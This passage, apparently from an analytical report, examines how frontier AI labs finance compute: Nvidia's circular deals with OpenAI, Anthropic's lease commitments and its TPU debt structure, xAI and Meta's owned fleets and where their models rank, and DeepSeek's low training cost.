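| Value of shares in the lab | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Total gain or loss | +7.5 | +20 | −1.5 |

After the first sale, the supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than when it started. Its accounts are accurate, but they don't show whether the lab will ever buy chips with its own money. If it doesn't, the supplier's revenue from the lab drops to zero, and the supplier has to write off $9 billion of shares at about the same time.

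The final loss is only $1.5 billion, because the supplier in effect bought the shares with chips that were cheap to make. That assumes no one else wanted the chips. In a shortage, the supplier could have sold them to another customer for $10 billion in cash and made a $7.5 billion profit, so backing the wrong lab would leave it $9 billion worse off. But the investment wouldn't inflate sales in a shortage, because the supplier would have sold the chips anyway.

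Unlike an investment, a guarantee requires no money from the supplier at first. The supplier reports the revenue from its chips and loses cash only if the customer fails.

### The argument over circular deals

Critics objected as soon as Nvidia announced the letter of intent. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon said it would "clearly fuel circular concerns", and Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. When a supplier funds its customers' orders, its revenue overstates what buyers would spend without its help. Other companies may then build factories and data centres for demand that disappears once the funding stops.

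The deals also concentrate risk. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a major customer, most of its $30 billion stake and up to $105 billion under the guarantee. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports a wider worry that such ties could threaten the financial system. Telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent took a similar risk in the late 1990s by lending money to young telephone companies, and they took heavy losses when many of those companies collapsed.

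Nvidia rejects the comparison with circular finance, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease" and that it could find another tenant for the Ohio site. But the guarantee matters only if OpenAI doesn't pay, and whatever stopped OpenAI from paying might well have reduced other companies' need for compute too.

A better defence is that manufacturers have long financed their customers. Brady cites General Motors and General Electric, and suggests that the AI deals differ in scale and in the uncertainty around the product. A carmaker that lends to its customers isn't faking demand if they drive the cars and repay the loans. By the same test, OpenAI's orders are sound if its users eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

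So far, customers have paid for most of the chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Brady cites. If it rose evenly from $20 billion at the start of the year, customers paid about $26 billion over those nine months. Compute at $50 billion a year would have cost about $37.5 billion over the same period, so as a rough estimate, revenue covered 70% of the compute cost, before staff and other costs. The $50 billion revenue figure is about $20 billion lower than one that circulated among investors a month earlier.

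Investors had to cover the rest, and the $122 billion round alone would pay for more than two years of compute at the 2026 rate. Nvidia provided a quarter of the round, and the other $92 billion came from other investors. Some of them, including Amazon, also do business with OpenAI, so the round is weaker evidence of independent confidence than its size suggests.

Nvidia's sales don't depend much on this money either. Its revenue in the six months to October 2026 was $212 billion. Even if OpenAI had spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia chips in that time, that would have been only 14% of the total. Nvidia's stakes in AI companies are worth almost $100 billion, so the portion of revenue that it funded itself could be higher, although part of that value probably comes from rising share prices rather than cash Nvidia invested. Chips were also scarce, so other customers would probably have bought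 many of those that went to OpenAI.

The objection is much stronger for future orders. The $600 billion of compute that Nvidia hopes to supply to OpenAI through 2030 is 12 times OpenAI's annualised revenue in September. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year, so revenue must also triple or investors must cover a growing gap. At a rent of $10 billion per gigawatt a year, 30 gigawatts would cost $300 billion a year, six times the September revenue. OpenAI has grown that fast before, but from a much smaller base.

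Friar answers that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears. Such flexible contracts limit OpenAI's losses if demand is lower than expected, but they leave more of the risk with suppliers and landlords. The 20-year lease in Ohio seems hard to reconcile with that policy.

### Competition among suppliers that can pay

OpenAI's deals have given Nvidia's competitors large orders they might not otherwise have won. In 2023, OpenAI relied on a single compute provider. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Amazon among OpenAI's partners, as well as Nvidia. Friar says credible alternatives help OpenAI keep prices down. Jalapeño gives OpenAI an alternative of its own.

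But these suppliers have had to offer more than chips. AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is taking 2 gigawatts of its GPUs, as James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant too, although OpenAI lent Cerebras money to expand production. That loan is a partial exception, since it shows that a supplier short of cash can still win an order if the customer wants its chips enough.

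Of the chipmakers, Nvidia can offer by far the most financing. It has announced partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, though the agreements were not yet final. Huang has said that Nvidia may support up to 25% of the value of some projects, according to Fortune (2026).

AMD could hardly match the Ohio guarantee. Its revenue was $13.4 billion in its latest quarter, so $105 billion is about two years of sales for AMD but less than one quarter's sales for Nvidia. AMD would also risk more on each deal if its gross margin were lower than Nvidia's. In the example above, a supplier with a 55% gross margin would lose $3.5 billion if demand failed, compared with $1.5 billion at 75%.

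Nvidia's credit support also keeps competitors out, because Nvidia provides it in exchange for exclusive chip sales (Hess 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). The first phase in Ohio is more than twice as large as OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. With limited exceptions, OpenAI can't install AMD's chips or even its own there.

Chip startups have the least to offer OpenAI in shares. At its January valuation, all of Etched would be worth less than a tenth of AMD's warrant.

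## Anthropic: computing capacity paid for with leases and debt

Anthropic has paid for its growth with more long leases than OpenAI has, on chips and buildings that lenders finance. Its share-sale prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November, gives the most detailed public view so far of what an independent frontier developer earns, spends and owes.

Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic may not have received all of it, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their shares.

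### High revenue and a small capital budget

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $482 million on property and equipment, or three cents for each dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) also reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. Capital spending was low because cloud companies bought most of the chips and Anthropic paid rent, which counts as an operating cost.

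| US$ billion | 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.63 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −8.1 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) takes the 2025 figures from Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion that year. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore lost similar amounts per dollar of revenue. The third-quarter compute figure is from TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

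Anthropic spent 23 times as much on compute in that quarter as the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic says this compute costs significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. If the premium were 25%, for example, Anthropic would have paid an extra $1 billion in the quarter. Long contracts avoid that premium, but they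 commit Anthropic to years of rent before it knows how much its customers will buy.

The company's net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but nearly all of it was an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and under accounting rules the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

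Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had therefore used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money. A new lab could not necessarily reach the frontier for that amount, because Anthropic's suppliers had paid for most of the hardware and, by 2026, its customers were covering most of the rent.

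### Five totals for the same commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion. They differ because the company kept signing contracts as the totals were being compiled, and because journalists counted different things.

| Total (US$ billion) | What it counts | Part that Anthropic must pay in any case |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Contracts with six partners in the draft prospectus | About 80% |
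| 542–567 | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Not broken down |
| 630 | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases in the October prospectus | 70%, or $441 billion |
| About 800 | A rounded total from the October prospectus | Not broken down |
| 900.9 | All purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 10 November, mostly for compute and infrastructure | Not broken down |

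Forlini gives the second total and Tully the third. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion is close to the sum of Tully's total and the estimate for later capacity, which is $755 billion to $780 billion. The largest total, $900.9 billion, is Anthropic's own, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It may be incomplete, because Anthropic's figure for the same commitments a week earlier, $895.4 billion, left out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

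In the draft, four suppliers account for $413.7 billion, or 80%, of the $518 billion that Anthropic must pay in any case. It had committed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion to leases on equipment supplied through Broadcom. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it "must pay Google the difference", according to the draft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November the minimums for Google and Microsoft had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so it doesn't owe rent on a data centre that is late.

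Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, are much less binding. Under the first deal, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

Of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has promised to pay, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year. The total is about 13 times that, and the first year's payments alone would slightly exceed it, before any spending on staff.

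Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. It had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. To narrow the gap, Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years. So far, though, customers have greatly increased their spending, and the number paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026.

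### How the $34.5 billion chip financing works

In June 2026, Anthropic arranged to use more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs without buying them. The investment firm Apollo led the lenders, which included Blackstone and several banks. Apollo (2026) called it "the largest private financing ever executed". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the deal works.

Anthropic first agreed to lease the TPU systems for five years. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from the lenders, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. A company set up for a single transaction is called a special purpose vehicle. It lets lenders judge one lease and one set of machines without assessing the rest of Anthropic's or Broadcom's business.

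The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

They supply the money in three classes, called tranches, which differ in risk and interest.

| Tranche | Amount (US$ billion) | Interest rate | Order of repayment after a default | Broadcom's backstop |
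|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the systems, gave the A1 and A2 lenders a backstop, which is a promise to cover part of their loss if Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale doesn't raise enough to repay A1 and A2, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

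If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and Broadcom arranged for the racks to be sold, the lenders would recover the following amounts, excluding interest and selling costs.

| Sale price of the racks (US$ billion) | A1 and A2 recover from the sale | Broadcom pays A1 and A2 | B recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

The B lenders get nothing from a sale unless the racks fetch more than $30 billion, or 87% of the debt. Few chips hold their value that well for long, so these lenders depend mainly on Anthropic continuing to pay. The A1 and A2 lenders depend much more on Broadcom.

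### Why 2.75 points is an upper limit

The A2 lenders accept 5.75% interest and the B lenders require 8.5%. On $24 billion of A2 debt, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year when the debt is fully drawn. That figure overstates what Broadcom's backstop is worth to the A2 lenders, because they also have first claim, ahead of the B lenders, on the proceeds of any sale of the racks.

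Without the backstop, the A2 lenders would still be repaid before the B lenders, so they would presumably accept less than 8.5%. If they wanted 7.5%, for example, the earlier repayment would be worth 1 point and the backstop 1.75 points, or $420 million a year. Nobody can observe the actual split, because no tranche has one advantage without the other. The most the backstop could be worth is therefore 2.75 points, as Epoch AI argues.

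This limit applies only to the interest rate on money that lenders were willing to provide. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion total, or 13%, came from lenders without a backstop. If Anthropic had tried to raise the full amount that way, it might have had to pay more than 8.5%, or it might have fallen short. The backstop could then be worth much more to Anthropic than the interest gap.

### Loans for the buildings

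The TPUs also need data centres with power. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at different sites. Each leases its site to Fluidstack, the cloud company whose rent Google partly guarantees, and Fluidstack rents it to Anthropic.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, if the tenant misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer. Even with Google's support, the $3.2 billion loan carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 debt. Epoch AI suggests that lenders want compensation for possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

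The first lease on the Lake Mariner buildings runs for ten years, and Anthropic's lease on the chips runs for five. If demand for compute weakened before the second set of chips was in place, Fluidstack would still owe rent on the buildings, and Google might have to pay it. In July, TeraWulf reported that it had since leased a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky directly to Anthropic for 20 years.

### Whether money limits growth

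Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main evidence is that Anthropic's programme attracted nearly $50 billion of debt, although the company had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025.

The lenders took on most of the risk after Anthropic's revenue had grown well beyond $9 billion. The partners announced the $34.5 billion deal, about 70% of the debt, on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion by May. The lenders may have begun negotiating earlier.

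Anthropic's later accounts support the conclusion better. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after a funding round in May, but still had to pay a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter. It had enough money, but was evidently short of chips and powered sites that it could use at once, or had ordered too few of them in advance.

But the debt deals don't show that investors will lend this much to Anthropic alone. Lenders provided 9% of the $49.7 billion without a supplier's backstop, and the rest depended at least partly on the credit of Broadcom or Google. Suppliers may also finance Anthropic directly, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini.

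Broadcom could not easily repeat the first deal's terms on the scale it plans. Broadcom (2026) says the platform should support more than 20 gigawatts for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. The first deal provided slightly more than one gigawatt and exposed Broadcom to a loss of up to $29 billion. Twenty gigawatts on the same terms could expose it to nearly $580 billion, or almost nine years of its AI chip revenue at the rate of the quarter to July 2026. Its exposure at any one time would be smaller, because labs would be paying off the first leases while later ones began. Even so, lenders would probably have to accept a larger share of the risk without a backstop.

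Google's money is limited too. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders also have to consider Google's backstops when deciding how much more it can safely borrow.

### If Anthropic's revenue stalls

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The easiest way to see how much the company depends on growth is to compare its possible revenues with the payments it has already promised.

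The table covers the 17 quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and starts with $203 billion, which is the $122 billion of cash plus all the money from the listing. In this scenario, Anthropic pays the $451.6 billion of commitments due in that time, raises no new money and buys no extra compute. It also pays $96 billion for staff and other costs, calculated by holding these at their third-quarter level without the donation charge.

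| Revenue per quarter | Total revenue (US$ billion) | Total payments (US$ billion) | Balance at the end of 2030 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the third-quarter level | 144 | 547 | −200 |
| Third-quarter level | 288 | 547 | −56 |
| Twice the third-quarter level | 576 | 547 | +232 |

The money would last until about early 2030 if revenue stayed flat, or until about early 2029 if revenue fell by half. Both dates assume that payments are spread evenly after the first year. Anthropic pays some staff costs in shares, so the cash might last a little longer. It could also cut jobs or end contracts that allow it, but it couldn't avoid most of the compute bill.

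Anthropic therefore has a few years to recover from a bad year, mainly because shareholders have supplied so much cash. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute purchases around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which implies roughly a one-in-ten chance of a worse result. Anthropic has signed many of its largest contracts since then, so it may now have less room for error.

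The losses from a default would depend greatly on why Anthropic's revenue had fallen. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with competitors' models. If customers left Anthropic for another lab, that lab would need more compute and might lease the same TPUs. The racks would then keep much of their value, and Broadcom would lose little.

The backstops protect lenders well against the failure of one lab, but less well against a fall in demand for AI as a whole, which would be much worse. Broadcom would then have to pay the lenders just as other labs wanted fewer chips, the same problem Nvidia faces with its guarantee for OpenAI. Google might have to cover Fluidstack's rent while earning less from its cloud and losing money on its Anthropic shares. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor is most likely to have to pay at the time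 it can least afford to.

### Labs without such suppliers

Broadcom's Hock Tan described the platform as a way to fund chips for AI developers "who otherwise might have difficulty getting access to our technology", according to Webull. His remark suggests that even some important customers could not easily finance the chips on their own.

A smaller lab could copy the legal structure, since any company can set up a special purpose vehicle. It would have more trouble persuading lenders that it could still pay in the fourth and fifth years than covering the higher interest rate. On $1 billion of chips, paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% adds at most $27.5 million a year, while repaying the principal over five years takes an average of $200 million a year.

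Even the B lenders, who had no backstop, lent to a company with annualised revenue of more than $47 billion that had just raised $65 billion from investors. A new lab with little revenue can't offer lenders that security. It would probably have to pay much of the rent in advance with money from shareholders, or find a supplier willing to guarantee its payments. Broadcom and Google had strong reasons to support Anthropic, because it was ordering TPUs by the gigawatt and Google owned part of it. They have much less reason to take the same risk for a lab that needs a few thousand chips.

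## xAI and Meta: large computing fleets without the leading model

Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute. xAI and Meta mostly bought theirs, xAI with money from Elon Musk's investors and Meta with its advertising revenue. In late 2026 both had good models but neither had the best, which suggests that money and chips aren't enough to produce the leading model.

### How xAI built Colossus

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and put its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the first group of chips there was running after 122 days, and the first group at Colossus 2 after 91. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. Few companies have built so fast, though the comparison favours Colossus 1 because its building already existed. xAI also brought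 in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and residents objected to the pollution.

The filing gives capital spending for the whole AI business, and most of it presumably went into Colossus. Revenue includes advertising on the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025.

| SpaceX's AI business, US$ billion | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
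| Revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | 4.0 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

SiliconANGLE reported the second-quarter revenue and loss, and *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) gives the capital spending. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity, spent only three cents per dollar of revenue on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

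xAI could not have paid for this from its own sales. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired it on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's stated plan is to put data centres in orbit, where they would run on solar power, starting as early as 2028. The merger also gave xAI a richer parent. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX expected its June share sale to bring in about $74 billion. At the second-quarter rate, that would cover some 14 months of the AI business's capital spending.

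### Why leasing to a rival can pay better than training

In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, although SpaceX's June amendment allows this only after the first three months.

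SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus 2 and wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly for inference, which suits Colossus 1's mix of older and newer GPUs. In a large training run, the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones, but in inference an operator can easily divide users' queries among separate groups of chips.

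A company that owns its chips spends about the same on them whether it trains on them or rents them out, so the real cost of training is the rent it gives up. Anthropic pays SpaceX $5.27 per GPU-hour, but many of the leased GPUs are faster than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s (300,000 H100e). If the other roughly 105,000 GPUs in the lease are GB200s, the whole lease covers about 540,000 H100e at about $3.20 an hour each. At that price, the 5×10^26 FLOP training run that costs $800 million at $2 an hour would cost SpaceX about $1.3 billion in lost rent.

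A new Grok would have to earn back that rent and the cost of the experiments behind it, and SpaceX had few customers for its models. SpaceX's whole AI business, including X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, compared with a full rent of $3.75 billion a quarter. The chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had more demand than its chips could serve. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute, so $1.25 billion of rented chips might bring in about $2.1 billion.

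Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that the infrastructure is a valuable business whatever happens to Grok, and calculates that the rent would repay even double the disclosed building cost in 2.2 months. That implies a disclosed cost of about $1.4 billion, which almost certainly excludes the chips. The leased capacity would have cost about $23 billion, assuming Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt and as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The rent would repay that in a year and a half, before electricity and staff costs, which is still an excellent return on a three-year lease.

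The lease soon showed up in SpaceX's accounts. One customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, helped by a lease to Google and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, including $2.37 billion from its satellite internet business. Rockets and AI together therefore made about $0.4 billion, after AI alone had lost $1.3 billion the quarter before.

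The short notice period lets SpaceX take the chips back if Grok needs them, but it also lets Anthropic leave long before SpaceX recovers the cost of the buildings and chips. SiliconANGLE puts the contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion. That is less than a third of the headline value of the Anthropic lease alone, probably because most of the rent is cancellable. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, so losing a large tenant could strain its finances.

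SpaceX is also strengthening a competitor. At the full rate, payments on this one lease equal 38% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. But refusing the lease would have cost SpaceX $15 billion a year.

### How much of Meta's compute goes to its frontier lab

Meta had about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute and more than OpenAI was using. Meta Superintelligence Labs used about one million, including some that Meta rented.

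Much of the rest runs the recommendation systems behind Meta's feeds and advertisements, which are now large transformers too. Outside estimates that Epoch AI cites suggest that computing was split about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025. Meta has since given frontier AI priority, so the lab's share has probably grown. But advertising provides nearly all of Meta's revenue, so taking chips away from it would cost Meta money, much as SpaceX would lose rent if it trained on Colossus 1.

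Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, or 36 cents for each dollar of revenue. That was more than five times what xAI spent, but far less relative to revenue. Starting in late 2025, Meta also rented compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The CoreWeave contract alone was worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031.

Meta spent heavily on people as well. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally recruited top researchers, offering them enormous pay packages and "industry-leading levels of compute".

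### Where their models stood in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Grok 4 briefly led an early version in July 2025. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

Both companies came close to the top in the second half of 2026. In August, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). In September, Muse Spark 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use, took third place behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October,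 scoring 56, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 57, at least seven points more than Muse Wonder Full, which had previously led it by three.

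The tests probably account for most of that change. The new version bases 60% of the score on questions or answers that developers can't see, which hurts models tuned to public tests. It also gives a quarter of the weight to science, including a test of research tasks on which models behind the leaders score much lower. Either change could have hurt Meta, and the published results don't separate their effects. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, which covers work with PDF documents.

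Meta still trailed the leading models in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60 points. Muse Wonder, the version of Meta's model that developers can buy, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta does better among small, cheap models, where Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

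Other measures also favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also leads GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built with specialist data companies (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

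### Why the chips were not enough

Neither lab had as many chips to work with as its parent's size suggests, which partly explains why neither has the leading model. In Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, Meta's lab ranked fourth of five in chips available and SpaceXAI fifth. Their failure to lead is therefore weak evidence against the view that compute decides which lab has the best model.

Anthropic is a better test of how much compute matters. It had about a third less than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and probably less than Google DeepMind, yet in November 2026 its model ranked above both of theirs on the Intelligence Index. The compute figures are almost a year older than the ranking, and Anthropic has added a lot of capacity since. But it was already competing closely with OpenAI when it had less compute, so research and product choices seem to matter at least as much at this scale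 as another few hundred thousand chips.

A late start does little to explain why xAI and Meta lack the leading model. xAI began eight years after OpenAI and two after Anthropic, and within about two years it had completed the largest known training run. Meta had run an AI research laboratory since 2013, though it started again in 2025 with new leaders and a new division.

Staff turnover is hard to judge, because people leave both struggling labs and labs that are changing course. Six of Musk's eleven xAI co-founders had left by February 2026. Six months later, Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3, from that spring. The departures may have slowed xAI, but they didn't stop it from improving.

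Research direction probably mattered more. Grok 4 may be one example, since it improved only modestly despite record compute. Meta had built its reputation on Llama, a family of open-weight models, and fell behind before switching to the closed Muse models. Five months after the first Muse Spark, it ranked third on the index. More compute for the lab may also have helped, so the quick recovery doesn't prove that the new direction caused it.

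Paying customers give a lab feedback as well as revenue. When people use a model for their daily work, the lab learns where the model fails and can train on some of that information. SpaceX gave this as a reason for its partnership with Cursor, whose users produce a steady record of coding requests and corrections, and later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. About 117 million people a month used Grok's features in early 2026, compared with around a billion users for OpenAI. Meta doesn't need AI customers to pay for its chips, but it has had less of this feedback from businesses than Anthropic has.

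Money and chips got both companies close to the frontier, which is more than most AI developers have managed, but two successes don't show that any rich company could do the same. Amazon and Microsoft also own huge fleets but have no model near the top of these rankings. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Amazon's and Microsoft's own labs use, so those labs may never have tried on the same scale as xAI and Meta.

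Colossus 2 may not yet have had its full effect on Grok, because SpaceX was still training Grok 5 there when it filed its prospectus. The results at xAI and Meta also can't show that a huge fleet is necessary, because both companies had one. Labs that have tried to keep up with far fewer chips provide better evidence on that question.

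## DeepSeek and other Chinese labs: following the frontier with less money

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab financed by its founder's hedge fund, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and said it cost $5.6 million to train. The final training run of Grok 4, seven months later, cost nearly 90 times as much. DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs have since stayed within months of the best American models on far smaller budgets. Their results are the strongest evidence that a company can get close to the frontier for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic spend.

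### What the $5.6 million paid for

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching it to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the last stage, which brings the model's answers closer to what people want, took 5,000.

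The figure of 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, and V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so pre-training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. To do that in the stated hours, each chip had to sustain about 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary rate.

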